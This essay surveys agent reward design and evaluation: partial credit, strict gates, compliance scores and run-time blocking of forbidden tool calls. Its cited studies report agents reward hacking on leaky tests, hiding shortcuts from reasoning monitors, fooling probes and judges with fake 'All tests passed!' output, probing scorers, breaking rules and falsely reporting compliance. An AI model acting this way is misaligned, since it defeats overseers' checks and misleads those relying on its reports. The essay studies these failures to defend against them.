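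On an easier set of problems, this happened in only six of ten runs, and about 70 updates later on average. Group-relative training probably explains the difference. If the agent cheats in one of 16 attempts and fails in the other 15, the cheating attempt has an advantage of +3.75. If eight of the others succeed honestly, its advantage is only +0.85, the same as theirs. A hard gate is therefore most vulnerable on tasks that the agent almost never completes. Designers should first close the loophole, for example by running the tests where the program can't change them. Models trained without the loophole ended up far better at programming than models trained with it and penalised for using it.

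Trained models also take shortcuts when only one score counts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests this with seven agents that must improve a prediction program as much as possible. Each agent gets 180 tasks, which cover three problem types, three dataset sizes and two prompts, with ten versions of each combination. The agent can see its score on a public test set but never on a hidden one. Each public test set contains a shortcut that doesn't work on the hidden data.

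In the first type of problem, the same devices or users appear in the training data and the public test. The quantity to predict depends partly on measured features and partly on a fixed offset for each device. A program can legitimately learn the effect of the features, or it can look up a device's earlier values and copy the offset, which fails on the hidden data because the devices are new. The second type contains near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so a program can beat 50% only by luck or cheating.

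Half of the prompts asked only for a good score. The other half also warned against relying on leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Language-model judges decided whether each final program cheated:

| Agent | Cheated without warning (%) | Cheated with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
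| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The column with the warning is the fairer measure of cheating, because without a warning an agent might reasonably treat a device's past values as ordinary data. The warning made a large difference only for GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. It cheated in 46.8% of the runs that recorded any.

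In the runs that both judges classed as cheating, six of the seven agents showed that they recognised the problem at least 88% of the time, so most of the agents did not cheat out of ignorance. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not reduce cheating. They cheated in 56.3% of runs with this instruction and 55.6% without it.

Hidden data works better than instructions. Every cheating program whose predictions were scored by average error did worse on the hidden set, with a median gap of 1.005, compared with 0.012 for honest programs. A reward based on the hidden set would therefore not have rewarded the lookup. (The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.) Hidden unit tests help for the same reason, because a model can't hard-code the answers to tests it has never seen.

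Newer agents seem to cheat less than these. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, on a 25-scenario benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%. Models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. The scenarios differ from those in *BAITBENCH*, so the results don't show how much any developer has improved.

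A capable agent can also study the verifier, so hiding the test data is not enough if the agent can reach the scoring program. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a general way to cheat and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). METR, the independent evaluator that published the investigation in August, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

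Partial credit can sometimes make a final score harder to game. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the competition score, their agent gamed a task that asked for the words expressing a tweet's sentiment. Instead of training a model, it wrote code for the scoring formula and used that code to search each test tweet for a promising phrase. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of feedback, because the agent, a small language model, often failed even to load the training data, and every failed program got the same score. Their progress markers don't lower the reward for the shortcut, because a valid submission receives only its score as reward. But the markers reward a failed program for getting further, which gives the agent a way to learn the intended method.

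### Hiding a violation instead of avoiding it

A penalty discourages whatever triggers it, which may not be the violation itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often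 as before.

If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and those it openly mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring hacking-related terms would have seen a 61% improvement while the model was cheating more.

Penalising a recorded action is harder to evade than penalising what the agent writes in its reasoning. If an agent issues a refund before verifying the customer, the call appears in the log whether or not the agent writes about it, so the agent has to stop making that call to avoid the penalty. If the penalty is for a sentence such as "I'll skip verification", the agent can omit the sentence and still skip verification. The penalty may then remove evidence of the violation without preventing it.

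An agent can still game a check that relies on records of its actions. If the detector only checks for calls to the refund tool, an agent could send the same money as a goodwill payment. The rule should cover every call that moves money, and the tools should create the log so that the agent can't edit it.

Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is not to train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning remains useful for spotting misbehaviour. The comparison run supports this policy, although it is only one run. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a similar approach, in which reinforcement learning is based on actions and outcomes but never on the reasoning. The speaker concedes that an earlier training stage, in which the model imitates examples, still puts some pressure on what it writes.

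A model's reasoning can become dishonest even when it isn't graded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, led the model to cheat while its reasoning described a genuine attempt.

Misleading reasoning can also make violations harder to detect. In a British government test, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Exame adds that OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse, and that reasoning has helped monitors in other tests. A program doesn't need the reasoning to enforce a rule it can check from the log.

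### Training against a monitor

Fixed rules can't catch every cheat, so designers sometimes penalise whatever a trained monitor flags. In their main experiments, Wong and colleagues tested this on the programming problems with the replaceable test function. They used two kinds of monitor, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is a larger language model that reads the answer. Qwen3-4B wrote no separate reasoning, so both monitors assessed only its answers.

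With simple penalties, most runs still ended in cheating under either monitor, and the models were little better at programming than before training. Against the judge, the model learned to make its cheating look legitimate, and some programs printed "All tests passed!". With a monitor, 29% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without one, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also up from 5%.

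The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first relied on kinds of cheating that the probe had always missed. Once cheating was common, the model's internal activity also shifted, so the probe scored the model's answers lower than it would have scored the same text in the original model. The model received no information about the probe except the penalty.

The detection inequality from earlier helps to explain these failures. Cheating is worthwhile for the model if the extra reward exceeds λ(q − f), where λ is the penalty, q is the share of cheats that the monitor catches and f is the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. Replacing the tests gave a reward of 3.5. An honest attempt that compiled and had a 35% chance of success had an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, so cheating gained 1.95. With a penalty of 3, q − f had to be above 0.65 to deter cheating. A monitor that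 is right 90% of the time is accurate enough (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8), but one that is right 80% of the time is not (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). q can also change as the model learns to mislead the monitor. In the first three runs against the judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% for this reason.

Wong and colleagues confirmed that learnable errors were the problem by simulating monitors that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can't exploit random errors because they have no pattern to learn. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to which monitor will keep working when a model is trained against it.

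They then changed the monitors, the way they applied them and the problems:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Weak or rare penalties | Did not stop cheating |
| Heavier or more frequent penalties | Less cheating, but more evasion of the probe |
| Dropping answers flagged by the probe | Internal activity no longer shifted, but some cheating continued |
| Dropping answers flagged by the judge | No benefit |
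| Training the probe on this particular cheat | No run ended in cheating when repeated, and little cheating in new runs |
| More capable judge | Less cheating and better programming |
| Letting the judge reason first | Helped one judge and harmed another |
| Easier problems | Less cheating, with or without a monitor |

A heavy penalty can lead the model to give up on the task to avoid being penalised, much as in the inaction trap. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had the highest weight, 40% of runs collapsed because the model learned to give only wrong answers that the probe scored favourably.

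Dropping a flagged answer from the update puts less pressure on the monitor than penalising the answer, because training gets no direct signal about how to lower the monitor's score. But cheats that the monitor misses still earn full reward. The probe trained on this particular cheat suppressed cheating in new runs, but the model's internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the original probe, so that protection might not last.

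The combined lessons worked well in one of two other settings and partly in the other. In a medical chat, the model earned 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. It learned to flatter patients, another case of partial credit rewarding the wrong behaviour. Using more sensitive monitors and easier questions, plus either a stronger judge or the removal of answers flagged by the probe, cut this behaviour by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by at most 1.2 points.

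In the second setting, the model wrote short biographies and received a higher reward for including more facts, so it made facts up. A simple judge penalty had no effect, but the improved judge cut the cheating rate by 86 points. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points because it caught about 30% of the facts the model invented during training.

Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds per condition, so their results are more reliable than most in this field. But they tested only one small model, on single-answer tasks without tools, and they knew the loopholes in advance, which designers of agents usually don't.

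### What a cheat has to fool

A gate with several independent checks is much harder to cheat by accident than partial credit. Suppose an agent happens to fake each of the five refund checks in 1% of attempts, independently. Under partial credit, each fake earns 0.2 by itself, so training can reinforce faking in about 5% of attempts. A gate rewards a fake only if the agent also completes or fakes the other four steps, and the agent would fake all five by chance only once in ten billion attempts.

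That protection shrinks as the agent improves. An agent that can do four of the steps properly needs to fake only one, most likely the hardest, and the gate gives it the full reward. A gate with a single check has the same weakness from the start. If 1% of attempts pass it by cheating, more than a quarter of groups of 32 attempts will contain a cheat, and on hard tasks that cheat may be the only attempt with a positive advantage.

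An agent games a gate or checkpoint by getting the verifier to accept bad work, so these checks should be strict, even if they reject some good runs. A violation detector should be sensitive, even if that means more false alarms, because an agent games it by going unnoticed. Wong and colleagues recommend this setting for monitors. Neither adjustment helps if the agent can edit what the verifier reads.

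The post *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. Changing the reward may therefore change an agent's willingness to cheat as well as its opportunities to do so.

Combining the designs makes cheating harder only if their checks fail in different ways. In the first three runs against the judge, the model learned tricks that also lowered the accuracy of three other judges by 30% to 34%, although it had never trained against them. The same misleading explanation may therefore get past a gate, a graded score and a violation detector if they all rely on similar language models. It would not get past a database check or a rule applied to the tool log, because neither depends on what the agent says about its work.

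## What strict, partial and compliance scores tell an evaluator

An average partial-credit score can mislead even when no agent has gamed it. Suppose one agent finishes half of its tasks perfectly and does nothing on the rest, while another does exactly half of every task. Both average 0.5, but their strict success rates are 50% and 0%. The first agent saves its users from doing half of the tasks, but with the second, someone has to find out how far it got on every task and then finish it.

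If a complete success scores 1, the average partial score breaks down as

average score = S + (1 − S) × F

where S is the strict success rate and F is the average score of the runs that failed. F is 0 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. If the verifier reads only the final records, neither number reflects broken rules, since run B, with its refund before verification, gets full marks. An evaluator therefore needs at least three numbers: how often the agent finishes, how far it gets when it doesn't, and how often it breaks a rule.

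### Equal partial scores, unequal completion

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) reports strict and partial scores for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim from emailed receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email changes the task while the agent is working. The verifier checks the computer's final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, which the agent can complete in any order. A task counts as strictly completed only if the agent earns full credit.

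The table shows results from June 2026, so it is more useful for comparing the two measures than for judging current agents. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Model and setting | Partial score (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Average score on failed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 54.8 | 20.6 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 49.5 | 13.0 | 42 |
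| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 49.3 | 18.5 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 49.1 | 13.9 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 48.9 | 18.2 | 38 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 22.3 | 4.6 | 19 |

Rows two to five have almost the same partial score, but their completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. That difference is only about six tasks, so some of it may be chance. The gap between the two measures is much larger on tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, where every model compared had a completion rate of zero but partial scores stayed high. Someone who saw only the partial scores might expect these agents to finish some of those tasks.

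The checkpoints are far from independent. If an agent passed each of 27 independent checks 54.8% of the time, it would complete a task about once in ten million attempts, but the observed rate is one in five. Successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and an average over all tasks doesn't show which ones.

### Partial scores on very hard tasks

When nearly every run fails, strict scores can't distinguish an agent that almost finishes from one that never starts. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of professional tasks, such as producing machining instructions or financial workbooks, developed with more than 250 industry experts. On the 38 hardest public tasks, most agents completed none, but their average scores ranged from 0% to about 13%.

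The two measures can also rank agents differently. On the easiest tier, GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of tasks with the Codex agent software and 32.8% with a simpler program called ALE-Claw, but its average score was higher with ALE-Claw, at 67.4% compared with 64.7%. A developer who wants finished work would choose Codex. The ranking by average score is uncertain because the 2.7-point gap is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across repeated Codex runs, which is about two points.

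Checkpoints are more informative when the evaluator keeps the individual results. An agent that passes two checkpoints out of five might pass the first two or the last two, and the developer would need to fix different things in each case. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 181 office tasks with about five checkpoints each. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 50.3% of the checkpoints and completed 20.4% of the tasks. When it worked from screenshots alone on tasks involving several applications, 49% of its runs had failed by the second checkpoint. Examples of failed runs suggested trouble with opening files and moving information between applications.

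On the hardest feasible tasks in *WindowsWorld*, Gemini 3 Pro passed about twice as many checkpoints as Qwen3-VL-Plus (30% against 15%) but completed fewer tasks (three against five). The completion counts are very small, and Qwen3-VL-Plus was also the judge. Its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators, but having a contestant as judge is still a concern when the results are this close.

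### Averages that already contain a gate

An average score doesn't always measure partial progress. In the most common scoring pattern in *Agents' Last Exam*, a run must first pass a gate, such as a check that a machining program never crashes the cutting tool into the part. The verifier then measures the quality of runs that pass, for example by how closely the finished surface matches the design. A run that fails scores 0, however much of the work is right. Other tasks average the items on a checklist or the scores of several files.

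Some outputs, such as video clips and rendered scenes, need a language model as judge. Sun and colleagues give the judge a rubric of narrow yes-or-no questions tied to visible evidence instead of asking for an overall impression, and a program adds up the answers. They reject a task if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks correct.

Because of the gates, a 50% score here doesn't mean the same thing as a 50% score on *OSWorld 2.0*. A nearly finished job with one disqualifying fault scores 0 here but could score over 90% on *OSWorld 2.0*.

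Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, also sets the score to zero if a run fails any mandatory requirement. The benchmark has 25 tasks that the agent completes from a single instruction and 25 in which a simulated bank employee answers questions, approves actions and changes instructions. Four models attempted each task eight times. These are the single-instruction results:

| Model | Average score | Full passes out of 200 | Zero scores out of 200 | Tasks passed all eight times |
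|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 110 | 71 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 77 | 95 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 84 | 112 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 68 | 121 | 1 |

Gemini has a higher average score than Opus, even though Opus has more full passes, because 28 of Gemini's attempts earned partial credit, compared with 4 of Opus's. Neither the average score nor the number of full passes measures consistency. Gemini passed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once but none of them every time, while Opus passed 17 at least once and 6 every time. Grok passed just one task every time. A bank that wants to automate the same job every day would care most about how many tasks a model passes every time.

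On the tasks with a simulated employee, which model had the highest average score depended on the judge. Opus led Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510 when GPT-6.1 Sol judged the runs, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus judged the same runs. Opus had the most full passes under both judges, whose full-pass verdicts matched 98.6% of the time. Changing the verdict on one mandatory requirement can raise a run's score from zero to most of the credit without making it a full pass, so the average can move a lot while the number of full passes barely changes. Rupawalla treats the differences between models on these tasks as inconclusive.

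Very different failures can also produce the same score of zero. On nine tasks that required approval for a payment or similar action, Gemini acted without valid approval or for the wrong amount in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it acted, Sol in 13 of 63 and Opus in 11 of 61. Grok never did so in 67 attempts, yet it had the lowest average score on the tasks with an employee when Sol was the judge. On the single-instruction tasks, 173 of the 574 attempts that reached the right main decision left required actions undone. An evaluator should record the reason for each zero, because unauthorised payments and unfinished jobs need different fixes.

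### How often the verdict is wrong

All these scores depend on the checks behind them. For *OSWorld 2.0*, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules, then two people completed each task and several leading agents attempted it. The developers looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, a check that tests only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route. They also looked for correct work that lost credit over harmless formatting differences, and removed tasks they couldn't make clear. Model judges determine 11.5% of the total score, and programs determine the rest.

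Wrong verdicts are common on established benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

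If 10.7% of failures were really successes, an agent with a reported success rate of 20% would have a true rate of nearly 29%. But the error rate differs between benchmarks. Five of 23 failures on WebArena were really successes, and none of the 24 on WorkArena were. The audit also didn't check runs that the benchmarks had scored as successes, so some of those scores may be wrong too.

Partial scores add another source of error, because a judge can be too generous on every criterion. *iOSWorld* (2026) has 133 phone tasks with about eight criteria each. One judge tested there gave an average score of 0.83, where human annotators gave 0.70. That 13-point error is more than twice the spread among the first five rows of the *OSWorld 2.0* table.

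Evaluators must also decide how to handle runs that never receive a valid score. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on 82 of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, counts a task whose setup failed as zero, while *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, leaves such attempts out. With 82 tasks, this choice can change the score by up to 1.2 points for each invalid run, so a report should state how many runs were invalid.

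### Success reached through violations

Success rates can also be too generous, because a verifier that checks the result may accept a run that broke the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose procedure-aware evaluation, which scores each run on four axes:

- Utility is whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own definition.
- Efficiency covers time, tokens, tool calls and unnecessary steps.
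- Interaction quality covers how well the agent served the user, including whether it respected their wishes and answered their questions.
- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent's actions followed policy, and whether it told the truth about the policy, the data and its own actions.

The gate multiplies the utility score by six yes-or-no checks, so a run that fails any of them no longer counts as a success. Four concern procedural integrity: whether the agent took only permitted actions, described policy accurately, gave accurate data, and did what it said it did. The other two are whether it respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions.

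They applied the gate to three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described at the start. Each model attempted every task four times.

| Model and domain | Reported success (%) | Success after the gate (%) | Share of successes removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 56 |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68 | 16 | 76 |
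| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi without the gate but lower with it. The gate also reduced measured reliability. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the gate.

These violation rates are far above the 1% to 5% that Yu found among successful airline runs on the successor benchmark. The two studies differ in their models, their tasks and what they count as a violation. Yu checked the agent's actions, whereas Cao and colleagues also count false statements and unanswered questions. Disallowed actions made up only 35% of the violations in GPT-5's airline successes. The gate gives an incorrect refund estimate the same weight as a forbidden cancellation, and Cao and colleagues suggest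 grading violations by risk in future. A compliance rate is hard to interpret without a breakdown by violation type.

GPT-5 also judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags. This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations were real, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

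Some harm falls outside both the task and its rules. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a project as requested and exposed a secret access key in one of the project's files. A completion check would have caught this only if someone had thought to include it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports such side effects separately from the task score.

### Compliance without completion

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so a high compliance score doesn't show that the agent completed its task. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested 16 systems on 555 business tasks such as orders, refunds and support requests. Each task has its own checks, which may cover the agent's actions, their order, its replies and the final records. A run succeeds only if it passes every check for its task.

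For 165 tasks, the list includes something the agent must not do, such as call a forbidden tool, use another customer's details or change a protected record. With 16 systems, that makes 2,640 trials:

| Result | Trials | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 1,764 | 66.8 |
| Did nothing forbidden, but failed another check | 644 | 24.4 |
| Did something forbidden | 232 | 8.8 |

The compliance rate is the sum of the first two rows, 91.2%. But more than a quarter of the compliant trials failed for another reason. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be missing because the agent refused to take it, failed to act at all, or never had access to the tool. An evaluator can't tell which of these happened from the compliance rate alone.

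*WindowsWorld* has a similar problem with its 12 impossible tasks, where the right response is to say that the task can't be done. The UiPath agent did best on them, with 50%, but completed only 3% of the easiest tasks and none of the harder ones. It often declared tasks unfinished, which happened to be correct for the impossible ones.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by pairing each rule with a version of the task that permits the same action. An agent that refuses in both versions is merely cautious or unable to do the work. In one scenario, a payment needs two signatures but has only one. The agent can stop and report the missing signature or use an emergency option to pay anyway.

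In all 97 scenarios with a rule, the agent can fully reach the goal only by breaking the rule. A strict success rate that ignored the rule would therefore give the best scores to the agents that broke it most often. The researchers tested 12 open models with and without persistence, which consisted of instructions to keep going until the task was done and automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early.

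| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without persistence (%) | Violations with persistence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7 | 8.5 |

With persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool in 98.3% of document-rule violations, so ignorance doesn't explain them. The average also covers very different models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. A model can also have a low violation rate because it doesn't act. gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool, even when the task permitted the action.

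Agents' own reports are poor evidence of compliance. Lee and colleagues examined a sample of runs in which a model broke a rule only with persistence. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 such runs, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. The benchmark scores violations from tool logs and server records, which the agent's report can't change.

### The case for one headline number

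People choosing between models need a ranking, and a developer with six scores can advertise whichever looks best. *sudo L7* calculates a partial score weighted by the severity of each failure, but ranks models only by how often they meet every crucial requirement. Dong and colleagues also keep success rate as the main score, although they want a diagnosis of each failure beside it.

This is a good argument for choosing a strict headline number in advance, but a much weaker one for publishing nothing else. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, eight systems scored within 2.9 points of each other, so the headline number hardly separates them. Their results in particular fields differ far more. Muse Glimmer 30B ranked 12th overall but first in customer support. On the hardest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, most agents tie at zero.

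The best headline score is the share of runs that complete the task and follow its rules, with completion, partial progress and violations listed separately beneath it. In a weighted average of the three, a higher completion rate could hide an increase in violations.

### What to record during training

A training log should be more detailed than a leaderboard, because the developer has to notice when the agent starts learning the wrong thing. It should list the training reward separately, even if that reward combines several of the other measures. It should also show the strict success rate on tasks outside the training set, the distribution of partial scores, the violation rate for each rule, how often the agent takes a restricted action when it is allowed to, and a separate count of runs without a valid score.

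The distribution of scores matters because the average score of failed runs can fall when the agent improves. Suppose 20 runs out of 100 succeed, 40 score 0.9 and 40 score 0.2. The failed runs average 0.55. If training turns all the runs at 0.9 into successes, the strict success rate rises from 20% to 60%, but the average of the remaining failures drops to 0.2. *Bank-World* counts the runs with zero, partial and full credit, which makes this change easy to recognise.

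Several combinations deserve attention:

| Change in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reward rises, strict success stays flat | The agent is collecting partial credit or gaming a check |
| Strict success and violations both rise | Breaking the rule helps the agent finish |
| Violations and permitted uses both fall | The agent is avoiding the action altogether |
| Partial scores rise, zero scores stay common | Progress is limited to tasks the agent could already start |

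Evaluators should report the violation rate both for all runs and for successful runs. If half of all runs fail before reaching the restricted action, an overall violation rate of 10% means that 20% of the runs that reached it broke the rule. The overall rate may rise only because a more capable agent reaches that action more often.

### Does a partial score predict later success?

The evidence so far doesn't establish that full successes will follow a rising partial score, though developers often treat it as a sign that they will. The web-navigation study by Wang, Gooding and colleagues found that sub-goals separated successes from failures fairly well, but it compared the two within the same runs. In the pass-rate experiments on programming, an early lead from partial credit had disappeared by the end of training.

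A direct test would start with tasks that an agent fails in, say, all 16 attempts. Researchers would record its average partial score on each task, train it further, and check which tasks it can now complete. The further training should use an all-or-nothing reward, so that the agent doesn't learn to raise the partial score itself. This reward gives no update on a task while every attempt fails, so any early progress on these tasks would have to come from what the agent learns on other tasks.

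Suppose there are 200 such tasks, and the agent later solves 60 of the 100 with the highest partial scores and 20 of the other 100. This would be only some evidence that partial scores predict later success, because easy tasks tend to produce both high partial scores and early successes. The partial score would have to predict better than simple measures of difficulty, such as how long the task takes a person or how often other agents complete it. A stricter test would be to train several copies of the agent with different random seeds and check whether, on the same task, the copies with higher early scores solve it sooner.

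The researchers could then repeat the test with partial credit in the reward. If partial-credit scores predicted later success only when they were left out of the reward, they would be useful for monitoring progress but would make a poor reward.

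## Whether to train a rule in or block violations at run time

Training can make violations rare, but it can't rule them out. If a penalty cuts unverified refunds to one in 1,000 and the shop handles 100,000 refunds a month, about 100 still go to people whose identity the agent never checked. With run-time enforcement, a program outside the model inspects each proposed action and blocks the forbidden ones, so if the program works correctly, it stops all 100. But it can block only the violations it can detect, and blocking an action doesn't complete the customer's task. The agent may keep proposing the same call, or give up with a legitimate refund still unpaid.

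Some organisations can't train the model at all because a vendor supplies and updates it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that support military staff. These organisations can still control the interface between the model and the systems it acts on.

### Which rules a checker can decide in advance

A block has to decide when it has seen only the start of a run. Some rules allow this and others don't, and temporal logic makes the difference precise. It adds operators such as these to ordinary logic:

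- G φ ("globally") means that φ holds at every step from now on.
- F φ ("finally") means that φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") means that φ holds until ψ does, or to the end of the run if ψ never does.
- O φ ("once") means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step.

| Rule | In temporal logic | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund before verification | (not refund) W verified | When the agent proposes the refund |
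| Never delete a customer's record | G (not delete) | When the agent proposes the deletion |
| Cite every search eventually | G (search → F cite) | When the run ends |

The refund rule can also look backwards, as G (refund → O verified). Run C satisfies either version because it never issues a refund.

A checker can enforce a rule in advance if the rule has a bad prefix, meaning a start of a run that no continuation can repair. An unverified refund completes a bad prefix, but an uncited search doesn't because the agent could still cite it later. *AgentLTL* therefore checks pure "eventually" rules only after the run ends. A deadline makes such a rule enforceable earlier. If the agent must cite a search within five steps, the violation is certain once five steps have passed without a citation.

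Another solution is to treat finishing as an action that the checker can block. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that follow company manuals. Its program keeps a list of open duties and doesn't let the agent finish while any remain. It can't make the agent perform them, and on one benchmark it stopped blocking after 25 tool calls. *VIGIL* (2026) includes rules that require the agent to perform a duty before it takes a later action, such as releasing a file. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the agent's whole plan before execution, which suits agents that commit to a plan in advance.

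### Blocking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, checks tool calls during generation. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C looks up any facts it needs, such as who owns the order, and adds the proposed call to the record of the run. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call, makes the same choice less likely and lets the model try again. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message.

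Deleting part of the output requires access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial providers don't offer. For their models, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts again. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, switching to this method raised the average output from 359 to 600 tokens per use of the model and lowered the completion rate from 42.1% to 36.5%.

The table shows results in per cent on the retail tasks of τ-bench. A run counts as completed only if it also follows the rules.

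| Model | Followed the rules, no block | Followed the rules, Agent-C | Completed, no block | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

Blocking didn't reduce completion here, though the definition of completion favors Agent-C because a run that finishes the task but breaks a rule gets no credit. Blocking mattered more when customers tried to get something forbidden. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. The main drawback was that Qwen3-32B took 44% longer per task with Agent-C across the retail and airline benchmarks.

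The guarantee covers only the rules someone has written down, and it assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime. It is also weaker for duties that come after an action. If the agent tries to end a run before fulfilling one, Agent-C records an error but the run still ends.

### What a blocked agent does next

Blocking can help an agent succeed when a forbidden action would have ruined the task. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the tools carry out some forbidden changes without returning an error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed four small checks in front of these tools. Success with GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. Blocking a forbidden cancellation prevents a permanent error in the database and gives the agent another chance, though the agent doesn't always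 take it. On one task, it kept triggering the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The checks also varied widely in accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues compared the blocks with the correct solutions, all 161 blocks by the cancellation check were right, but only 2 of the 42 by the baggage check were. The other 40 stopped changes that the task required.

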